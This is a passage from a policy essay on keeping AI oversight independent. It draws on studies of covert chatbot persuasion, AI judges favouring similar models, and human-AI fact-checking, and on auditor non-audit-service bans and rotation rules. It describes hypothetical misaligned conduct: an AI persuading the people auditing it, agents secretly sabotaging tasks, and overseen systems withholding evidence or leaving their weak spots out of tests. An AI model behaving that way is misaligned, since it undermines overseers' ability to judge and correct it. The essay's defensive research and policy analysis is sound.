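Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot platform and assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, but finished with one conversation in which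 a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade, and 40% of its users never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it.

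Lack of exposure would be less of an obstacle in oversight, since an evaluator asks about the model's safety all day. But it explains only part of the weak result. If the covert arguments affected only the 60% of users who encountered them, the average effect on those users was still only 0.057 standard deviations, about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A few passing remarks persuade people less than a sustained argument does. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the persuasive power found in studies hasn't appeared in the real world.

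In both experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade members of the public in discussions about policy or charity. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could persuade the people auditing it, but they did not test this. The results matter most for overseers who rely on long conversations with a model to decide whether it is safe. Scoring the model's actions against criteria written beforehand gives it much less opportunity to argue with the evaluator.

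### AI models that favour models like themselves

Much AI testing now uses one model to grade another's answers. Earlier research found that these AI judges prefer their own outputs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* whether they also favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own. If so, choosing a judge from another developer would not be enough to remove the bias.

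The study tested nine judges on 39 models, using 8,707 difficult questions in 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The study used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Across all the judges, the marks a model received correlated strongly with its similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble an accurate judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained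 statistically significant for every judge.

An AI judge that gives extra marks to models resembling it is biased in favour of particular parties, even though no fee or friendship explains the bias. This is closer to capture than what the experiments on people found. The physicians failed to detect wrong answers, but nothing suggests that they became more lenient towards ChatGPT.

#### How the similarity measure works

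Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how far their agreement exceeds what their accuracy alone would produce:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

The observed agreement is the average probability, across all the questions, that the two models would choose the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For a single question, this probability is the product of the probabilities that the two models assign to an option, summed over all the options.

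Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Let *p* and *q* be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and let each question have *n* options:

*chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) ÷ (n − 1)*

The first part covers cases where both are right. The second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong answer, assuming they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

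Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions with full confidence and get 80 right. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.653. Their similarity depends on how their mistakes overlap.

| Mistakes | Observed agreement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same 20 questions, same wrong answers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same 20 questions, different wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| As much overlap as chance predicts | 0.653 | 0 |
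| Entirely different questions | 0.60 | −0.15 |

An older measure, error consistency, would give the second pair a perfect score of 1 because it records only whether each answer is right or wrong. The newer measure rates models that share a specific misconception as more alike than models that only get the same questions wrong.

Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, evaluators will find it harder to get a second opinion that is independent in fact, even from a rival company's model.

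The study measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which is very different from judging whether an agent is hiding something. Its results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. All nine judges date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models. The marks given by more capable judges depended more on accuracy, which is encouraging, but even the most capable still favoured similar models.

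### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. Both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, and 20% if they miss exactly the same faults. The similarity measure covers the cases in between. A checker can only find a fault or miss it, so there is just one way to be wrong, and the similarity measure becomes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of misses. For these two checkers:

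*share missed by both = 0.04 + 0.16 × similarity*

With a similarity of 0.25, the two checkers both miss 8% of faults, and with 0.5 they both miss 12%. Out of 1,000 faults, 80 or 120 get past both checkers, compared with the 40 that a developer would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. The developer can find the true figure only by giving both checkers the same set of known faults and counting how many both miss.

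People's mistakes can also overlap with an AI's. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave more than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The model got about 31% of the questions wrong. People answered half of all the questions correctly, but their majority answer would have corrected fewer than a third of the model's mistakes (8.9% of all questions), probably because some questions are hard for everyone.

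### Why overseers need AI help anyway

Refusing all AI assistance would avoid these problems but leave most of the material unread. In one experiment by Google DeepMind researchers, unaided people checked about 25 AI-written sentences an hour. At that rate, one person would need nearly 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to check 50,000 sentences once. Agent transcripts can take longer to check because a single one can be far longer than a sentence.

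Velez and colleagues faced this problem in their own study. The group with the covert chatbot had 92,308 sessions, which would take one reader about 1,500 hours at a minute each. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the chatbot's remarks about basic income sounded natural or forced, and the platform removed closing paragraphs that Haiku marked as forced. The remarks came from DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, so Haiku was partly checking another Claude model. Given how AI judges treat similar models, it would be worth testing whether Haiku was more lenient with Sonnet's remarks than with DeepSeek's.

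The paper names the models and states that its researchers used AI tools to design, carry out and analyse the study. Developers should disclose at least as much when a model helps write, run or grade its own safety tests, because otherwise outsiders can't tell how much of the result depends on the system under test. Goel and colleagues also recommend reporting how similar a judge is to the models it grades.

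Accuracy is another reason to use AI. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of questions correctly, while the majority human answer was correct on 49.9%. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for catching AI agents that secretly sabotage a task, the model scored 57.8% and people scored 42.2%. The participants were not specialists, so trained evaluators might do better. But GPT-5-mini is a small model, and newer ones are much more capable.

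### Which kinds of help make people more accurate?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, offers the best evidence that AI can improve human checking. Paid raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which more reliable raters had already labelled. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the raters' majority verdict. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

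The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Showing its verdict and reasoning helped raters when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found worked better. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was correct, and did not fall where it was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, higher than the AI or the people alone.

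A tool that finds evidence therefore seems safer than one that also gives the overseer a conclusion. The raters could check a quotation against its source, whereas a confident verdict gave them a reason to stop looking. However, if the overseen system selects the evidence, it can still leave some out. The raters were checking facts on the public web, and an evaluator searching a developer's private records may have no comparable way to find what the tool omitted.

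Xu and colleagues had less success with a wider range of tasks. Dividing the work between people and GPT-5-mini by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the model alone, because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. On a subset where its confidence was low, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions, and people did not improve significantly where the suggestions were wrong.

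The researchers also had the model split difficult questions into smaller parts and pass the uncertain parts to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but didn't improve it on any of the three deception datasets. The parts tended to cover the topic of a conversation and leave out whether the AI in it was being deceptive. A person who saw only the questions the model chose could answer each one well and still miss the deception.

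AI assistance can also become less useful as raters gain experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after they had practised, the accuracy of individual unaided ratings on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer improved their ratings of the uncertain sentences. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

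## Which services should overseers refuse from the AI systems and companies they check?

An overseer who accepts help from an AI system has to decide which jobs that system can safely do. Accounting regulators have dealt with a similar problem by listing the services that auditors may not sell to the companies they audit. But auditors sell services to the companies they check, while AI overseers receive services from the systems or companies they check. AI overseers therefore can't simply copy the lists, though the reasons behind them carry over better.

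### What US auditors may not sell

Non-audit services are the consulting, bookkeeping, tax and other work that an audit firm sells to a company it audits. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107-204*, 2002) bars a firm from providing eight kinds to a listed company while auditing it, and lets the PCAOB add others. In Rule 2-01, the SEC (2021) divides these eight kinds into ten and defines each one. Most of the bans follow from three principles.

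| Principle | Services banned |
|---|---|
| Do not audit your own work | Bookkeeping and preparing accounts; designing financial information systems; valuations; actuarial work; running the company's internal audit |
| Do not act as management | Making or supervising decisions for the company; recruiting its executives |
| Do not advocate for the company | Promoting or dealing in its shares; legal services; expert opinions that support it in a dispute |

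Rule 2-01 also warns against shared or conflicting interests between the auditor and the company, including investments, loans and joint business ventures.

An auditor may provide the five services in the top row if it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to audit procedures. This exception would not allow an audit firm to value a subsidiary whose price will appear in the accounts, because the firm's own staff would later have to check the figure. The other five services have no such exception, since an auditor who has acted as a manager or advocate has taken the company's side whether or not the work affects the accounts.

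The SEC interprets self-review strictly. JD Supra describes SEC orders under which "preparing" a client's financial statements includes adding up line items from its internal books, changing their descriptions, and drafting or editing the notes. SEC staff guidance reproduced in PwC's *Non audit services* treats even supplying a template for the statements as participating too closely. Even these clerical-sounding tasks involve choices about how the accounts will look, which the auditor would then review. However, Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi find the SEC's rules less definitive than the Act about what counts as a non-audit service.

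### Approval, disclosure and the European cap

An American auditor may sell a company other services, including tax work, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The committee can approve each job or adopt a detailed policy, but it can't hand the decision to management. Congress made an exception for small jobs that nobody recognised as non-audit services at the time. Together, these jobs can't exceed 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year, and the committee must approve them before the audit ends. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* added two safeguards in 2003. Companies must disclose what they pay their auditor for each type of work, and a firm loses its independence if it pays an audit partner for selling other services to the client.

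The EU's list is longer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) bans payroll services and most tax work, although member states may allow some tax services. It also bars a firm from auditing a company's accounts if the firm designed the company's financial controls in the previous year, because those controls would still be producing the figures.

Permitted services need approval and also have a spending limit. According to the European Parliament's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities* (2014), fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the last three financial years. A company that paid €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million for its last three audits could buy up to €770,000 of these services, which is 70% of the €1.1 million average. Averaging makes it harder to raise the limit by inflating a single year's audit fee.

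A cap like this would have affected Enron, which paid Andersen more for consulting than for auditing. But a cap limits only the amount of money, and cheap advice on how to structure one transaction can compromise an audit more than an expensive software project.

### Do the bans improve audits?

In 2001, the SEC began requiring most public companies to disclose their auditors' non-audit services, which gave researchers much better data. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used this data and found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services were more likely to report earnings that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported earnings that depends on managers' estimates. Both patterns suggest that managers were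 adjusting the figures and auditors were letting them.

In the same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They studied financially distressed companies and found no significant association between how much auditors earned from other services and how willing they were to warn that a company might not survive. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

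These results conflict less than they seem to. An auditor who fails to warn about a company that then collapses can expect a lawsuit, whereas few people will notice an optimistic estimate of bad debts. Fees could therefore make auditors more lenient about estimates without stopping them from warning of a likely bankruptcy. However, researchers have to infer discretionary accruals from a statistical model, and their findings can depend on which model they choose. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) reexamined the question with an adjustment for each company's performance and found no systematic evidence that the fees had compromised auditors.

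*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not, using the fees paid to auditors for each type of service from 1995 to 2000. Fees for financial information systems or internal audit, both of which Congress had since banned, had no significant positive association with corrections. Fees for unspecified other services had some significant positive association. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections.

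The tax result supports accountants' long-standing argument against broad bans, which is that auditors learn about a company by doing other work for it. Someone who prepares a company's tax return learns which transactions are unusual and where its records are weak. But better-run companies may also be more likely to buy tax services from their auditor, and corrections include only the errors that someone eventually found.

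The studies don't show that the bans as a whole made audits more accurate. CFA Institute's *Audit Firm Business Model* (2019) notes that some people would go further and forbid auditors from doing any consulting for companies they audit. The tax evidence counts against a total ban. The case for the narrower bans rests more on investors' confidence and on the experiments in which people who had argued for one side could not then judge fairly.

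The bans also gave smaller firms a realistic chance to sell non-audit services to listed companies. The Journal of Accountancy reported that large firms' low audit fees had effectively shut some smaller firms out of this work before the law stopped large firms from selling both audits and other services.

Large audit firms have not always followed the independence rules. According to *Auditor Independence* (2024), the SEC alleged in 2019 that PwC had broken them in 19 engagements for 15 listed companies by providing prohibited services. In *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), the Texas accountants' society (TXCPA) notes that each of the four largest firms has violated the rules on non-audit services, and takes this as a reason to strengthen those rules.

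### Why the SEC relaxed its rules in 2020

In 2020, the SEC loosened some of its auditor independence rules. It left the list of banned services alone but narrowed the set of people and companies whose ties to the auditor can compromise its independence. The SEC (2020) said its staff had spent years dealing with technical violations that did not necessarily affect anyone's judgement. Under the old rules, an audit firm could lose its independence from a lender because one of its audit partners was still repaying a student loan to that lender, even if she had nothing to do with the lender's audit.

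Investment funds caused a larger problem. A fund may own hundreds of companies, and the old rules treated them all as related. If an audit firm's Spanish affiliate ran the payroll for a hotel chain in the fund, the firm would not be independent of an American company in the same fund, even though the two businesses had nothing to do with each other. Some companies had no eligible auditor because every qualified firm had such a tie.

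The SEC's solution was a materiality test, which disregards related companies that are too small to matter to their common owner. As the SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) records, the Council of Institutional Investors and the Consumer Federation of America objected that auditors' judgements about what is material vary widely. Most accounting firms supported the change, and many wanted it to go further.

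The SEC is reviewing the rules again, partly because of AI. Ho's *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026) reports that Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, has denied that the aim is to weaken them. CAQ's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) reports that the SEC will not propose a new rule before 2027. Hohl has also said that the rules may need to cover "AI-enabled business relationships and technological entanglements", in the words of Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026).

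### When the overseer is the customer

In those entanglements, the client provides a service to the auditor, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Audit firms are buying AI tools on a large scale. PwC, for example, has given its auditors a new suite of AI tools as part of a roughly $2 billion investment in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *PwC Looks to Suite of New AI Tools to Transform Corporate Audits* (2025). If the maker of such a tool were also an audit client, the auditor would be using the client's product to check the client's accounts.

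Rule 2-01 limits the benefits an auditor may receive from a client. The auditor may buy from the client as "a consumer in the ordinary course of business", but it may not otherwise have a direct business relationship with the client. It may not borrow from the client, apart from a few ordinary consumer loans, or let the client invest in it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic chose KPMG over the other large accounting firms for a partnership. If KPMG wanted to audit Anthropic's accounts, it would have to show that the partnership was an ordinary purchase.

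The exception for ordinary customers makes sense for word processors, which don't affect whether the accounts are right. It is much less suitable for an AI evaluator who pays the full public price for a model and then has that model grade itself, because the self-review remains even though the evaluator receives no subsidy.

The SEC's exception for work that will not be subject to audit procedures is a better starting point. The equivalent question for AI is whether the overseer's conclusion would rest on the system's output without an independent check. If so, the overseer should refuse the help. If someone else can easily check the output, the overseer can accept it within limits. This question does not apply to running the overseen system to test it, because the system is then the thing being examined.

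The table applies this question to seven services that an overseer might receive from the system it checks, that system's developer, or a closely related system.

| Service | Suggested rule | Substitute | Main cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching logs | Cap and disclosure | Another developer's model; keyword searches | Time spent reading samples |
| Summarising evidence | Prior approval | A model that the overseer runs itself | Weaker or slower summaries |
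| Writing tests | Prior approval; ban for the final set | Specialists; another developer's model | Fewer or more expensive tests |
| Grading results | Ban | Automatic checks; human graders; a dissimilar model | High when grading needs judgement |
| Drafting the verdict | Ban | The overseer writes it | A few days' work |
| Free credits | Cap and disclosure | Public prices; grants from elsewhere | Small evaluators may struggle to pay |
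| Seconded staff | Ban from the evaluation team | Specialists from elsewhere | Slower work and a smaller pool of experts |

### Grading and the verdict

The case for a ban is clearest for grading by the AI systems being checked, because the grades become the findings. The evidence of bias is also more direct than any researchers have found for consulting fees, since AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. A ban need not add much work when a program can check the outcome, such as whether an agent deleted a file or sent an email it was told not to send. Free-text answers take more work. At two minutes each, people would need about 333 hours to grade 10,000 answers. If another developer's model graded them all and people regraded a random 500, the human work would fall to about 17 hours.

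A ban on grading also needs to define a close relative, and the SEC's experience with investment funds is useful here. The ban should cover the system's predecessors and any model trained on its outputs. Banning every model with similar habits might leave evaluators with no capable judge, because the most accurate models increasingly make the same mistakes. A limit on measured similarity would be more practical. Evaluators should set that limit before they see any results. Otherwise they could decide afterwards that a convenient judge was different enough, and the investor groups' complaint about materiality would apply equally to them.

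The overseer should also write the verdict itself, and it loses very little by refusing help. A spelling check does no harm, but an edit for clarity can turn "we found evidence of sabotage" into "some results warrant further investigation". For a similar reason, the SEC treats edits to the notes as part of preparing the accounts.

### Searching, summarising and writing tests

Searching logs is different because people can check the transcripts the system did not flag. Suppose the system searches 50,000 transcripts and flags 1,000. The overseer reads 300 of the other 49,000, chosen at random, and finds no faults. If the reader would recognise a fault, the overseer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain one (the rule of thumb is to divide three by the sample size). That could still mean 490 transcripts with missed faults. Lowering that limit to 49 would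 take a sample of about 3,000, again with no faults found.

At five minutes per transcript, reading the smaller sample takes 25 hours and the larger one 250, while reading all 50,000 transcripts would take more than 4,000. A sensible cap would therefore limit the number of transcripts that only the overseen system has examined, and would be stricter where the possible harm is greater. A spending limit would do little, because an AI search can be very cheap. The overseer should also disclose the sample size, so that readers can estimate how many faults the search might have missed.

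Summaries are harder to check because the overseer has to read the original to find what they omit. Google DeepMind's raters did better with quotations than with the AI's verdict, so an overseer could accept quotations, each with its location in the source, and refuse conclusions. Someone outside the evaluation should approve any exception. The most likely request will involve material so sensitive that the developer lets only its own model read it. The person approving exceptions should first ask whether the overseer could install an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, inside the developer's secure environment. The overseer would control that model, though it may be less capable than the developer's.

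A system that writes its own tests may leave out whatever it does badly or miss attacks that a person would try. Using it can also reveal the tests to the developer, because the evaluator's requests usually pass through the developer's servers. People should decide which dangers to test and what counts as a pass. With approval, the system could produce 200 rewordings of a request, which a specialist can review in an afternoon. The final test set should not reach the developer's servers before the evaluator runs it. Test templates supplied by the developer need the same approval, for much the same reason that the SEC objects to auditors supplying templates for accounts.

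### Free credits and borrowed staff

Developers may give evaluators free credits, which pay for use of their models. Credits for running the system under test are a form of access, like opening the books to an auditor, while credits for anything else are a gift. Suppose an evaluator spends $400,000 of its own money on a project and receives $250,000 in credits. It uses $200,000 of the credits to test the system and $50,000 for an AI assistant that helps with the analysis. Only the $50,000, which equals 12.5% of the evaluator's own spending, should count towards a cap.

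No study shows what the limit should be. The EU's 70% seems far too high for a gift that the developer can withdraw at any time, and the 5% in the American exception is probably a better starting point. A strict cap could exclude universities and small non-profits, so it would work best alongside grants from someone other than the developer. The cap might also help independent toolmakers, who can't easily compete with a free product. Smaller accounting firms gained in a similar way when their larger rivals had to stop selling consulting alongside cheap audits.

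Rule 2-01 is a fairly direct model for handling borrowed staff. A former employee of an audited company may join its audit firm, but may not take part in or influence the audit of any period in which they worked for the company. An engineer on loan from a developer still works for that developer, so they should not join the team that evaluates its model. The developer's engineers should still answer the evaluator's questions, because nobody else knows the system as well. The evaluator should record their answers as the developer's claims, which still need checking.

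The learning argument for non-audit services also applies here. An evaluator who uses a model every day for ordinary work learns where it fails, and a ban on all use would prevent that. It makes more sense to restrict only the tasks that feed into the evaluator's judgement.

### Making the limits work

Overseers who work inside a developer will find these bans harder to follow than outside evaluators will. They often can't send records of an unreleased model to a rival's servers, and their employer's own models may be the best tools they have. An open-weight model installed in-house could do the grading, with people checking a sample. If the developer's own model has to search the logs, someone who isn't responsible for meeting the release date should approve its use. Outside evaluators could seek approval from a licensing body or an independent member of their own board. The developer's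 product managers should not decide in either case, just as an audit committee can't leave the decision to management.

Some breaches will be accidental. An evaluator may buy a transcript-search tool from another company and discover halfway through the evaluation that the tool runs on the model being tested. The American exception for small, unrecognised services suggests a reasonable response. The evaluator would report the problem at once, repeat a sample of the work with a different tool and get approval before publishing. If the tool had graded the results, the evaluator would have to grade them all again.

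Deliberate breaches are harder to catch, since anyone can paste results into a chatbot. The SEC expects the largest audit firms to run automated systems that track partners' and managers' investments, and to test compliance every year. AI evaluators could keep a similar record of every model they use in an evaluation, with the version, the task and the person who approved it. A reviewer could then compare that record with the developer's billing data to find any undeclared use of the developer's model through the evaluator's account.

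## Does rotation protect auditors, and what could be rotated in AI oversight?

Besides banning auditors from consulting for their clients, regulators can require rotation, which limits how long an auditor may serve the same client. The client must get either a new lead partner from the same firm (partner rotation) or a new firm (firm rotation). Regulators hope the newcomer will take a fresh look at the accounts, because they have no friends in the finance department and no earlier approvals to defend. But the newcomer also knows less about the company, and the dispute over rotation is largely about which effect matters more.

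### How long auditors may stay

Under the SEC's Rule 2-01, the lead partner on a listed US company's audit may serve for at most five years in a row and must then stay off that audit for five. The same limits apply to the concurring partner, who reviews the work. Other audit partners may serve for seven years and must sit out two. A firm with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners can skip rotation if the PCAOB reviews each affected audit at least once every three years.

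A cooling-off period covers auditors who leave to work for the client, as Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had done. If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the company's financial reporting, the audit firm loses its independence unless that person had been off the team for a full year before the start of the audit covering the year of the appointment. The penalty falls on the firm and on the company, which would need another auditor. The rule exempts junior staff who spent ten hours or less on the audit, and the audit committee can allow an emergency hire. Former partners in such jobs must also have no capital left in the audit firm and no influence over it.

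The EU requires both audit partners and audit firms to rotate. Under Article 17 of its audit regulation, key partners may work on a company's audit for seven years and must then stay away for three. An audit firm may serve a listed company, bank or insurer for ten years and must then stay away for four. Member states may extend the ten years to 20 if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it appoints two or more firms to audit jointly. Accountancy Europe (2022) counted 18 countries that allow a longer term after a tender, 15 of which allow ten extra years.

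Twenty years is a generous limit, but the auditors of Lloyds, Barclays and BP had all served for more than a century, according to The Irish Times' *Audit reform should not dance to the Big Four's tune* (2022).

### Why the United States rejected firm rotation

After Enron, Congress ordered a study of audit firm rotation instead of requiring it. TXCPA (2024) reports that in a survey by the GAO, the congressional watchdog, 79% of the larger audit firms and Fortune 1000 companies that responded believed changing firms raises the risk of a failed audit in the early years. Nearly all the larger audit firms expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20%. These were forecasts from respondents with a stake in the outcome, since the audit firms would have lost some of their oldest clients under rotation.

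The PCAOB reopened the question in 2011. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant who had led a PCAOB subcommittee that recommended rotation, argued that it would relieve pressure on auditors because they would worry less about losing long-standing clients. Opponents in Congress said rotation would be expensive, disruptive, and unworkable with so few large audit firms. In July 2013, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill that would bar the PCAOB from requiring rotation. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB dropped the idea after legislators pushed back, according to *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (Tysiac, 2014).

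### What happens when the partner changes

The best US evidence comes from confidential PCAOB records. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, 2017) used them to follow 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, through 3,852 changes of lead partner. If familiarity makes partners lenient, audits should get worse towards the fifth year and improve under the successor. Gipper and colleagues checked several measures, including corrections to accounts, discretionary accruals and the faults that inspectors found. They found no decline over the five years and little sign of improvement under the successor, although companies announced more corrections in the two years after a change. The sample was large enough to detect a change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year.

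Rotation did change the auditors' workload. In a new partner's first year, the audit took more hours and earned lower fees, and both trends then reversed. At larger clients, the incoming partner appears to have "shadowed" the outgoing one before taking over. Gipper and colleagues conclude that audit firms put in extra effort to keep quality from dropping when the partner changes.

The five-year limit may still be useful despite these results. Every partner in the sample was already subject to it, so the study can't show how a partner would perform after 15 years with the same client. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline.

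Other studies conflict with them and with each other. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (2014) found that the quality of US companies' financial reports fell after a change of partner. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors made more corrections to clients' accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The successor's corrections suggest that a new partner notices errors the previous one missed. The outgoing partner may have been fixing errors before someone else saw the files.

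The legal setting may explain part of the difference. Another Chinese study, by Firth and colleagues (2012), found that mandatory partner rotation helped in regions with weak legal institutions. American auditors already face lawsuits and regular inspections, which leaves less for rotation to fix. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the PCAOB, so the Chinese results may be the better guide.

In China, audit partners may return to a client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that those who returned tended to treat their former clients more favourably. Clients that had faced larger corrections just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back. A short break may do little good if the partner and client expect to work together again.

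### What happens when the whole firm changes

A new firm brings a new team and new methods. European auditors must publish their "key audit matters", the most significant issues they dealt with in an audit. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) tracked how these lists changed across 6,103 company-years in 29 countries. After controlling for other factors, a change of firm raised the share of new topics by 18.2 percentage points, nearly doubling it, while a new partner from the same firm raised it by 2.9 points.

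New firms also dropped more old topics. They added an average of 1.03 topics and dropped 1.12, compared with 0.53 and 0.61 in years without any rotation. The total stayed at about two and a half topics. A new firm therefore seems to look at different things more than additional ones. The lists don't show whether its judgements were right. Federsel found this shift in topics only in the year of the change.

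Italy has the longest experience of firm rotation, under a law passed in 1975. Until 2006, an audit firm could serve a listed company for at most three three-year terms. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2013), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, studied non-financial companies from 1985 to 2004. They expected auditors to be strictest in the last term, when they could no longer hope for reappointment. By DeAngelo's reasoning, management could then no longer threaten them with the loss of future fees. Accounts became more cautious in the last term, and investors seemed to trust the reported earnings more.

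However, an auditor also knows a company better in the eighth year than in the second, and this knowledge could produce the same pattern. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation* found that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change of firm than later. New firms charged 16% less in the first year while working 17% more hours, then recovered the discount through higher fees. The paper also reports that 58% of the Italian regulator's suspensions of audit partners concerned auditors in their first three years with a client.

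American companies change audit firms voluntarily, and data on those changes may show both effects. In the first year after a change, the new auditor was more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's controls, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with the audit. A fresh look could explain the reports of weak controls, and unfamiliarity with the client could explain the faulty audits. Companies that choose to change auditors may also have already had unusual problems.

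### Did the European reform work?

EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver* summarises research by Mnif and Bouassida (2026), who compared European listed companies before and after the reform. Discretionary accruals fell, which suggests better audits. But longer relationships between auditor and client were also associated with better audits, contrary to the reasoning behind rotation. The same reform package restricted consulting, strengthened audit committees and required fuller reports, so the overall improvement can't be attributed to rotation.

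The reform did little to increase competition. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* concluded that auditors became more independent between 2016 and 2020, while the four largest firms kept a high share of the market. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compared the affected companies with privately held firms, with the United States and with Italy, which already had rotation, and found that the reform reduced concentration little, if at all. In Federsel's sample, 72% of the companies that changed audit firms moved from one of the four largest to another. The EU also now has fewer auditors and audit firms, as Thomadakis (2025) notes in *A decade of EU audit reform*. Rotation reassigns existing auditors but doesn't create new ones, which is a bigger problem for AI oversight because it has fewer qualified people.

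### Rotating the people who check AI

Five years is probably too long for someone to keep checking the same developer's AI systems. An auditor gives one opinion a year on a company's accounts. If a developer releases a major model every two months, an evaluator who stays for two years will judge 12 of them. Each release gives the evaluator another chance to accept a slightly worse result because the last one passed, so it makes sense for rotation limits to count releases as well as years.

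A strict version of the American rule would waste scarce skills, because a specialist who had finished a term with one developer would be unavailable to that developer for years. Moving specialists between developers avoids most of the waste. For example, an evaluating organisation with three people who can lead reviews and three developers to cover could move each lead to a different developer when a term ends.

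| Years | Developer X | Developer Y | Developer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Lead A | Lead B | Lead C |
| 3–4 | Lead C | Lead A | Lead B |
| 5–6 | Lead B | Lead C | Lead A |

Each lead returns to a developer only after four years away, and the organisation needs no extra staff. The main problem is confidentiality. Lead A will arrive at Developer Y knowing Developer X's secrets, so the developers would need to accept binding limits on what information a lead may carry over. The plan also works only if any lead can cover any developer, which may not be the case if one is an expert in biological weapons and another in cyberattacks.

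Shadowing would preserve some of the knowledge, but it could also pass on the old lead's assumptions. As a compromise, the incoming lead could write a test plan before reading the outgoing lead's conclusions, and the outgoing lead could then point out anything missing from it. An organisation with only one qualified lead could use the American exemption for small firms as a model and have an outsider review its work at set intervals.

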